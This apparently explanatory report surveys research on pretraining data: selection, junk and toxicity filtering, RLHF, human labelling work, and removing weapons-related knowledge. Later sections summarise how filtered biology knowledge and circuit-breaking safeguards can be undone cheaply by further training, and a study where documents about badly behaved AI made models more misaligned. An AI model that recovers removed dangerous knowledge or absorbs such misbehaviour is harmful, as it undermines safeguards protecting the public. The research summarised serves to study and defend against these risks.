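The first bracket is the trained model's loss on the target minus its loss on the training text. The second is the same difference for a reference model that never trained on that text. Subtracting it corrects for some kinds of text being harder to predict. A Δ clearly above zero means better selection might raise the endpoint.

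In one experiment, models with 160 million parameters learned from seven kinds of text, and the target weighted all seven equally. When training also weighted them equally, Δ was only 0.076. One of the five mixing methods lowered perplexity by 3.5 partway through training, but by the end all five had perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, against 19.71 for the equal mixture. The researchers then removed Common Crawl text from training and made it the target, which raised Δ to 0.468. All five methods kept a large advantage, with perplexities of 40.2 to 41.1 against 49.2.

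A second experiment tested several filtering methods, each of which kept 60% of the text, using a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Training on all the text gave an average score of 17.2% on eight mathematics and science tests. When the target was similar web pages, Δ was 0.016 and no method consistently beat training on everything. When the target was a collection of mathematics training examples, Δ was 0.158 and the best method reached 31.3%.

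Both cases used the same eight tests, which presumably resemble the second target more than the first. The low scores with the first target therefore show only that selection didn't help when its target was ordinary web pages. Selection with a different target could still help on those tests. No experiment can use unlimited computing power, so a gain that persists at the largest budget tested could still fade at larger ones.

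The distinction makes sense of some of the results that Mizrahi and colleagues report. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on DCLM-RefinedWeb, first on 140 billion tokens and then on ten times as many. These are average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Further filtering | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| DCLM's classifier | 61.0 | 64.8 |
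| Similarity to the ten benchmarks | 62.3 | 66.5 |

The advantage of DCLM's classifier over no further filtering shrank from 5.0 points to 1.5, which looks like acceleration. The filter aimed at the ten benchmarks kept more of its lead, which fell from 6.3 points to 3.2. Both leads may have shrunk partly because points get harder to gain as scores rise. The researchers also ran 39 other tests after the longer training. The model trained on text matched to the ten benchmarks scored 44.2, the same as the model with no further filtering, so on average the filter had not helped beyond the benchmarks it targeted. The model trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier scored 46.3.

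Raw crawl beat the filters, which at first seems to fit the theory less well. Raw crawl differs a great deal from C4 or FineWeb-Edu, so a filter had a gap to correct. But filtering also forced the model to repeat a small amount of text. This repetition creates another gap, because the model fits repeated documents better than new ones. Wang and colleagues saw this when they limited their text to 300 million tokens. Spreading training over more of the available text then lowered the loss.

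Model size probably matters too. If a large model can infer the type of page from context, the wrong proportions of spam and textbooks do it less harm. In the test with Common Crawl as the target, the advantage of one mixing method fell from 8.95 points of perplexity to 5.31 when the model grew from 160 million to 1.1 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Junk is easier to ignore than falsehood

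Size does not help when good and bad text give different continuations of the same opening. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital. They worked out how much a filter helps in this situation, using a simple model whose probability for an answer is the share of relevant text that supports it:

gain = −log [ P + (1 − P) · w/c ]

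P is the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, w is the fraction of the wrong text that the filter keeps, and c is the fraction of the right text that it keeps. The gain is the reduction in loss on the right answer.

If half the text is wrong, and a filter keeps 10% of the wrong text and 80% of the right text, the gain is 0.58, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 50% to 89%. A filter that judges only style may keep the same fraction of both, in which case the gain is zero. If it keeps a larger fraction of the wrong text, for example because the conspiracy theories are well written, it makes the model worse.

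To estimate how much wrong text the crawl contains, Mohri and colleagues searched it for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 Mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, there were on average 2.80 supporting and 0.23 contradicting pages per question. The averages were 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy, 2.67 and 0.17 in college biology, and 5.89 and 0 in world religions. Many more pages were related to a question but neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer.

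With the figures for genetics, P is about 0.92, so even a perfect filter would reduce the loss by only 0.08. That supports the view that factual errors are not a strong reason to filter, at least for exam subjects.

But the researchers chose subjects with very rare keywords so that the search would work, and people probably spread fewer falsehoods about rare technical terms than about vaccines or broken mirrors. TruthfulQA's questions are about topics on which false answers are common, and the count covers none of those topics. The researchers call the count a brief check and accept that models trained on the full crawl may learn some inaccuracies.

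This also limits what the loss results mean for users. Low loss on C4 means a model predicts clean web pages well, including their mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine wants a correct answer, whatever web pages usually say. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, there is a gap between any collection of web text and what this person wants, so better selection could in principle produce a better model at any budget. That selection would have to favor true text, which the usual filters don't do. The finding that raw crawl eventually outperforms filtered text is therefore good evidence against discarding clumsy or unusual text, but weak evidence against removing fluent text that is wrong.

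### Junk at the end of training

The strongest experimental evidence that junk text does lasting damage comes from models that were already trained. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters more next-token training on posts from Twitter (now X), then repeated a short round of instruction tuning.

They defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Under the second, a language model classified posts by whether they were superficial or sensational, and its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time.

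The researchers then mixed junk and comparison posts in different proportions. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, when it was asked to reason step by step. Before the extra training, the model scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk | Short, popular posts | Superficial posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
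| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Scores on a test of finding information in long texts also fell, from 89.7 with no short, popular posts to 71.0 with only such posts. After training on short, popular posts, the model answered without reasoning first in 84% of its errors on the science questions. The shortness of the posts doesn't seem to fully explain the lower science scores, because choosing posts by popularity alone lowered the score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for length alone. Nobody has a good explanation for the larger effect of popularity.

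The damage was hard to repair. Further instruction tuning on 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data still left the model 17.3 points below its original science score. Further training on C4 helped less.

Other results are less convincing, such as the researchers' report that junk increased "dark" personality traits. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before any extra training, 39.7 after training on the comparison posts, which were long and unpopular, and 75.7 after training on short, popular ones. So even the comparison posts raised the score greatly. With superficial posts, the score rose and fell with no clear relation to the dose.

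These findings are compatible with large models coping well with raw crawl, because the models saw the junk at a different stage of training. In the Stanford experiments, models saw junk and ordinary text together from the start and could learn to tell them apart. In the brain rot study, they saw the junk last and, in the worst case, undiluted. When the junk was superficial posts, replacing a fifth of it with better text was enough to prevent any loss on the science questions. The brain rot study did not test pretraining from scratch, nor did the Stanford study test putting the worst text at the end. Until someone compares the two directly, a developer who updates a finished model with fresh social media posts has more reason to filter them than one who mixes the same posts into a full pretraining run.

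## Should harmful text be removed before training, or the model corrected afterwards?

A large model trained on both junk and good text can learn to treat them differently, and it may learn to do something similar with abusive text. A developer could leave insults in the training text and later teach the model not to use them, or filter them out so that the model learns as few as possible.

People who favour removal argue that post-training often hides what a model has learned without erasing it, so a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it back. People who favour correction reply that a model can't avoid insults unless it has learned to recognise them, and that filters also remove harmless text. The evidence so far favours correction for abusive language and removal for dangerous technical knowledge, though neither works well enough to rely on alone.

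### Correction with human feedback

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a system called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts. They had written most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 then trained on about 13,000 of these examples.
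2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The model from the first step answered 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r and learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss for a pair is

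−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If it scores the answer that the contractor preferred 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Nobody has to rate the answers in the third step, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a lot of training.

Correcting GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's pretraining. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

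The correction had mixed effects on the flaws that GPT-3 had picked up from its training text. InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still tended to accept false premises, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons.

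InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had built to measure toxicity, when the prompt also asked for respectful language. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The feedback seems to have taught the model to follow instructions about toxic language more than to avoid it by default. This isn't very surprising, because contractors had put helpfulness to the user first during training.

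Social bias did not improve. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as gender, and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between them, with a more uneven split indicating more bias. InstructGPT was about as uneven as GPT-3, and more uneven when the prompt asked it to be respectful. This fits the later finding that feedback left the prejudice against African American English almost unchanged. The contractors rated answers one prompt at a time, which makes it hard to notice a bias that appears only across many answers.

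### What toxicity filters cost

Removing abuse from the training text does make a base model less abusive. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents above a given toxicity score. They used the same prompts as Gehman and colleagues and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

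| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Even after the strictest filter discarded more than three quarters of the documents, a model trained on the rest often continued abusive text with more abuse. It also predicted text about as badly as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this damage probably comes from training on less text, and a filter that removed only abuse would do less harm.

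Filtering raised the model's loss more on some kinds of text than on others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Of the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted it better than text about European Americans. The loss on tweets in African American English was already higher than on tweets in the English more typical of white Americans, at 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same problem with other ways of reducing toxicity, which made models worse at understanding and continuing the dialect.

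Part of the cause is that the classifier tends to rate harmless text about minorities as toxic, which also makes filtered models look worse than they are. When people checked the outputs of the most heavily detoxified models, they found that most of those with high toxicity scores were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs from the model with the strictest filter that the classifier still rated as toxic.

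Checking the output worked better than filtering the training text. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used another classifier to pick an acceptable one. This cut the toxicity rate for non-toxic prompts from 44% to 5%. But the side effects of such a check are easy to miss because they may barely change the loss. If the check accepts at least a quarter of a model's outputs, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most (ln 4)/n per token. For 100 tokens that is 0.014, even if it blocks all the texts about women.

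Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and The Pile. Stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on examples of toxic and harmless text, which matters if a model will be used to moderate a forum.

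Toxicity filters also lowered scores on question-answering tests unrelated to abuse. With C4, a filter that kept 95% of the text reduced the average by 0.7%, one that kept 76% by 2.0%, and one that kept 61% by 2.7%. The smaller amount of text, which Longpre and colleagues suggest may be responsible, can't be the whole explanation, because removing the 8% of text least likely to be toxic raised the average by 1.7%. This inverse filter also gave the best results at recognising toxicity.

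Books may help explain this. The classifier scored them as the most toxic part of The Pile, because novels contain swearing and sex, but they were also among the best written. A toxicity filter therefore removes some of the most useful text in a collection.

### Why abuse in the training text can make correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further by deliberately adding abusive text to the training data. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

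Their explanation is geometric. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts such as toxicity correspond roughly to directions in that space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

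E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all j ≠ i

Here v_i and v_j are the directions, each of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Overlap matters for steering, a way to correct a model by pushing its internal state away from the toxicity direction while it writes. A push of size a along v_i also moves the state by a · (v_i · v_j) along v_j. If toxicity and informal speech overlap by 0.8, pushing the state 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech, compared with 1 unit if they overlap by 0.1.

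In a toy network with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, the patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled with others. Their entanglement dropped sharply as they became more common. Li and colleagues therefore expected a model trained on little abusive text to entangle toxicity with other concepts. Olmo-1B's internal states did separate toxic from harmless text slightly better after training on 4chan.

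The next table shows how toxic the models' outputs were on two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary web text:

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
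| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering applied to both, it was less toxic, at nearly the same loss. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but made its predictions much worse. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering and the C4 model under strong steering, since their losses are close. The 4chan model was then far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, so the advantage depends on the test and the strength of steering.

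Developers usually correct chatbots with further training rather than steering. Li and colleagues also tried supervised training on good answers, where adding 10% 4chan text to the pretraining data lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 28.0 to 25.8. With a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the same addition lowered it from 29.7 to 13.0. This larger drop suggests that such comparisons teach a model little unless it already represents clearly what it should avoid.

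I would not take 10% as a general rule. The models were small and had little training, and the figure came from adding text from a single forum to C4, which is unusually clean. Filtering had already removed every page of C4 that contained a word from the blocklist, and only 0.6% of its documents count as toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. A less heavily filtered crawl may already contain enough abuse for a model to learn the concept.

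### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers have a different reason to filter text about biological or chemical weapons, which is to keep a model from learning the answers to dangerous questions. They don't mind if it can still recognize that those questions are dangerous.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this kind of removal on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which were about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed all of them. A milder version, which they used only for the last 50 billion tokens, ran the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

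The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. When models had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge or common sense.

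Filtering out harmful text before training was harder to undo than correcting the model afterwards. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not teach the filtered models the harmful material. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods could withstand.

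Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web could find such papers. Circuit breaking helped prevent models from using such information, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both further training and a helpful document in the prompt.

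Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a model's performance on questions about such weapons by 33%. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the 33% refers to the loss of 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the model had beaten chance. Scores on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. The model's accuracy was not far above chance even without filtering, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

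The experiment also showed that choosing a classifier is hard. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, and instructing a large language model to spot harmful text did best on their test documents. But when they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the filter slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. Versions of the same large model had written the test documents, which probably differ from real web pages.

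### What it costs to put the knowledge back

How long the effects of filtering last matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, measured this on protein models. These models learn from amino acid sequences as language models learn from text, but they fill in hidden parts of a sequence instead of predicting what comes next. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

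Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008. On viral proteins, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones, and the gap grew with model size. When tested on predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins between the smallest size and the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins. The effect varied widely across viruses, and a single family accounted for most of it.

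Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing knowledge cheaply by training the filtered models further on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D operations, that is less than half a percent of the computing used to pretrain it. They also estimate that the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, though "more than ten times as resistant", could be reversed with less than $100 of computing.

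These figures don't include what it takes to find the right data. That is reasonable for proteins, since most sequences are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues think data would be the main obstacle for someone attacking a language model, and they point out that the test questions and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. I find this only partly reassuring, because anything a filter removes from a web crawl was on the web, and an attacker could look for it with the same sort of keyword list and classifier that the developer used. The attacker would still need to know how to do this and sort through a great deal of text.

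The cost of recovery rose with model size, from under $2 of computing at 150 million parameters to the figures above at 3 billion. It might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested this at the scale of the best open models. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind.

Active suppression might raise the cost of recovery further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that deliberately raised the model's loss on the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. If the same factor held for the largest protein model, recovery would still cost only about $1,600.

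A company that keeps its model's parameters private doesn't have to worry about strangers retraining the model in this way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, suggests that such a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. Biologists who work on vaccines, for example, need some of the knowledge that a filter removes. The company could make the full model by teaching the filtered one the missing material, instead of training a second model from scratch.

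### Marking and adding text during pretraining

Developers can also keep harmful text in the pretraining data but change what the model learns from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. When people used the model, the software started each text with the "good" marker.

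Suppose that 5% of the sentences that follow some opening are insults, and that the classifier marks 90% of the insults as bad and makes no other mistakes. Of every 1,000 sentences, 955 are then marked as good, and 5 of those are insults. A model that matches its training text will produce an insult about 0.5% of the time after a "good" marker, instead of 5%, and will still keep what it learned from the insults marked as bad.

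In the experiments, this method cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It did better than filtering and three other methods at reducing toxicity and at preserving general ability, which the researchers measured by how closely the model's predictions matched GPT-3's. It also worked better than normal pretraining followed by correction with the same markers, even when the correction used 1.6 billion tokens. These models had only 124 million parameters. The same classifier placed the markers and scored the output, so the result partly reflects how well the models learned to produce text that this classifier rates as less toxic.

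The approach has a weakness when it comes to dangerous facts. Chen and colleagues point out that the model still learns them, and a user might find a prompt that makes the model reveal them.

Another option is to add training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that AI systems pick up bad behaviour partly from the many stories and articles in which AI systems behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on extra machine-written documents about AI. Documents about badly behaved systems made the models behave worse, while documents about well-behaved ones reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

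Adding text has worked less well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to supplement their filtering by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about those threats. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

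### Manners and facts

O'Brien and colleagues noted that their results seem to contradict the work on toxicity. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues filtered out harmful text, but after safety training their filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using text from 4chan. When O'Brien's team attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining* with further training, the filtered ones weren't consistently more resistant either.

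Their proposed explanation is that abuse is a tendency, while dangerous knowledge is a set of precise facts. A model that has read few insults can still put one together from ordinary words and a general understanding of anger, and no realistic filter removes all of that. Making a particular virus more infectious requires exact details, which are hard to guess and appear in relatively few documents. If those documents are removed, the model can't work out the details from the rest of its training text.

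A polite assistant has to recognise insults, summarise a novel that contains them and help a moderator delete them, but it rarely needs a recipe for a weapon. Consistent with this, the strictest toxicity filter that Welbl and colleagues used removed 78% of C4 and damaged the model badly, while the biology filter removed about 8% of documents with no visible effect on general tests.

This is still a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, filters and tests. They measured toxicity by what a model writes, but dangerous knowledge by whether it can answer questions. A direct test would remove abusive text from one copy of a collection and text about dangerous biology from another, train the same model on each, and then attack both trained models the same way.

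If the distinction holds, it should apply to other flaws. Passwords and private phone numbers are precise facts that a model doesn't need, so they should be removed before training, like information about weapons. Popular myths are closer to insults, which are better corrected afterwards, because a model trained without the superstition about broken mirrors can't tell a worried user that it is false. Dangerous requests fall in between, because an assistant has to recognize them to turn them down, and a model trained without any text on the subject may fail to. A separate classifier trained on the removed documents could recognize these requests, as long as the model runs on the developer's own computers.

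## Where do developers still pay for human data work, and what does it buy?

Developers now spend most of their money for human data work on post-training, where people write good answers, grade a model's outputs and build tasks to train it on. They pay for very little human work on individual web pages. For years, people also labelled most of the examples used to train classifiers that detect insults or dangerous requests.

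Pretraining on web text removed much of the cost of labelling examples for each new task, but the paid work moved to a later stage and grew. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In the first half of 2026, one supplier of this labour took in more than $100 million a month.

### The price of a million tokens

The table below compares these kinds of work by their cost per million tokens, or about 750,000 words. For steps that run on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, it uses the price of $2 an hour assumed in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025).

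The crawling figure comes from a hobby project, andrewkchan.dev's *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (2025), and the figure for rules comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models. Both figures are based on pages instead of tokens, so the table assumes 1,017 tokens per page. That is the average for the dataset described in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion pages.

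*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports how long the classifier took to select FineWeb-Edu. The last row combines Kandpal and Raffel's assumed typing speed of 30 words a minute with the top rate for lawyers in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

| Step | Source | Arithmetic | Cost per million tokens |
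|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | andrewkchan.dev | $462 for 1.02 trillion tokens | $0.0005 |
| Filtering by rules | *Olmo 3* | $11,300 for 257 trillion tokens | $0.00004 |
| Trained classifier | Penedo and colleagues | 6,000 hours × $2, for 15 trillion tokens | $0.0008 |
| Labelling by a small language model | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 90,000 hours × $2, for 24 trillion tokens | $0.0075 |
| Writing by a lawyer | Kandpal and Raffel; PYMNTS | 417 hours × $400 | $167,000 |

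The machine steps are priced per token processed, including tokens a filter then rejects. The crawling figure is also very low, because the crawler cut long pages short and ignored anything that needed JavaScript, and its builder did a good deal of unpaid work. *financing common crawl*, a blog post about the archive's tax filings, puts all donations to Common Crawl up to 2022 at about $4.2 million. That is nearly 2 cents per million tokens for the 240 trillion tokens the archive had collected by then.

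Even with the higher crawling cost and filters that discard 98% of the text, the machine steps in the table cost less than $2 per million tokens kept. Paying a person $15 an hour to read those million tokens once would cost $750.

The table leaves out the cost of deciding what the software should do. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare ways of processing text, which took about 80,000 GPU hours, or $160,000 at the same price. Running the classifier cost $12,000. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a training set written entirely by language models, also reports more GPU hours for development (about 9,900) than for producing the final text (6,145).

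### What the cheap steps buy

Filtering rules cost almost nothing and improve models modestly. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 new rules and kept three, which check for lines without end punctuation, repeated lines and very short lines. Together, the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Deduplication takes more processor time than filtering, and doing more of it doesn't always produce better models. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) reports 45,810 processor hours for filtering 60 crawls and 221,230 for deduplicating them. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 crawls against each other, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. The tenth of the text they kept from one 2013 crawl was worse than the nine-tenths they removed,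 and had more adverts and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

The classifier produces a larger gain, though mostly on school-like tests. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 350 billion tokens, one using FineWeb and the other FineWeb-Edu. The educational text raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC's science questions from 46% to 57%.

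A language model that labels every page costs about nine times as much per token as the classifier, but developers can use its labels for many purposes. The Essential-Web model labeled each page in 12 categories, such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. A researcher can select medical text by writing a query in a few minutes instead of training a medical classifier. Models trained on medical pages selected this way scored 8.6% higher than those trained on the best existing medical web dataset, but models trained on the equivalent mathematics dataset scored 8.0% lower than those trained on its best competitor.

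All four steps select from text that already exists. Developers pay experts for material they can't find on the web in a usable form, such as a lawyer's judgement of which of two contract reviews missed a clause.

### The market for experts

Mercor, a company founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers. It had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

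About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. For those six months, that would be roughly $410 million. Even this much money would have bought only a small fraction of a pretraining dataset. At an average of $100 an hour, contractors who did nothing but type could have produced about 10 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 33 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4.

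Advertised rates vary widely. PYMNTS lists up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. An earlier Bloomberg report, excerpted in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, put Mercor's contract rates at $20 to $185 an hour, while its competitor Surge AI offered up to $1,000 to start-up chief executives and venture capital partners.

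An advertised rate is a poor guide to what people earn, because the work may be irregular. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Dividing $410 million among five million people gives about $80 each for half a year, so most of them must have done little or no paid work in that time.

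beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine into what this work is like. One of the people in it had given up freelance journalism for content marketing, found that AI had automated much of that too, and then answered an advert for copywriting work at $45 an hour. She expected a scam.

Mercor expects people to account for a smaller share of its costs. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and according to the Chinese summary, the company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. The forecasts are for investors, so they deserve some caution, but they suggest that Mercor plans to sell more software and reusable material for each hour of expert time.

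### Labelling abuse in Kenya

Earlier data work paid far less and could be much more unpleasant. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text for a toxicity classifier. Sama's workers in Kenya read passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture, suicide and self-harm. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, though OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers told Time they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Time interviewed described lasting psychological harm.

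The highest rate for lawyers is 200 times the highest of these wages. This compares an advertised maximum in the United States with take-home pay in Kenya about five years earlier, so it exaggerates how much the industry has changed. Annotation pay also varied widely in 2023, from about $1 to $50 an hour, according to a magazine feature published that year by the journalist Josh Dzieza and cited by Kandpal and Raffel.

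This work also made automatic filtering possible. OpenAI wanted a classifier to check ChatGPT's answers and help remove abuse from later training text. Once people have labelled enough passages, such a classifier can check billions of pages for very little money. A cost table like the one above doesn't show what the labellers went through.

A language model can now do some of this labelling, as Llama 3 70B did when it rated 460,000 pages for FineWeb-Edu. This spares people from reading much of the worst material, but someone still has to check the model's judgements, which for abuse means reading at least a sample.

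### Documents and tasks

*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) argues that post-training needs so much new human work because it uses tasks, while pretraining uses documents. People had spent decades writing encyclopedias, papers, forum answers and software and putting them online for reasons other than training models, but nobody had been storing tasks in a form that a model could practise on.

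A task for reinforcement learning needs four parts:

- a world, such as a copy of a software project with everything needed to run it;
- an intent, or what someone wants done;
- tools for acting in that world;
- a grader that decides whether the attempt succeeded.

The training environment also has to return to exactly the same state after every attempt, so that the model can try again. Most human work doesn't leave a record complete enough to build such an environment. A web page may contain a finished contract, but it probably doesn't include the client's instructions, the drafts, the phone calls or a reliable way to score another lawyer's version.

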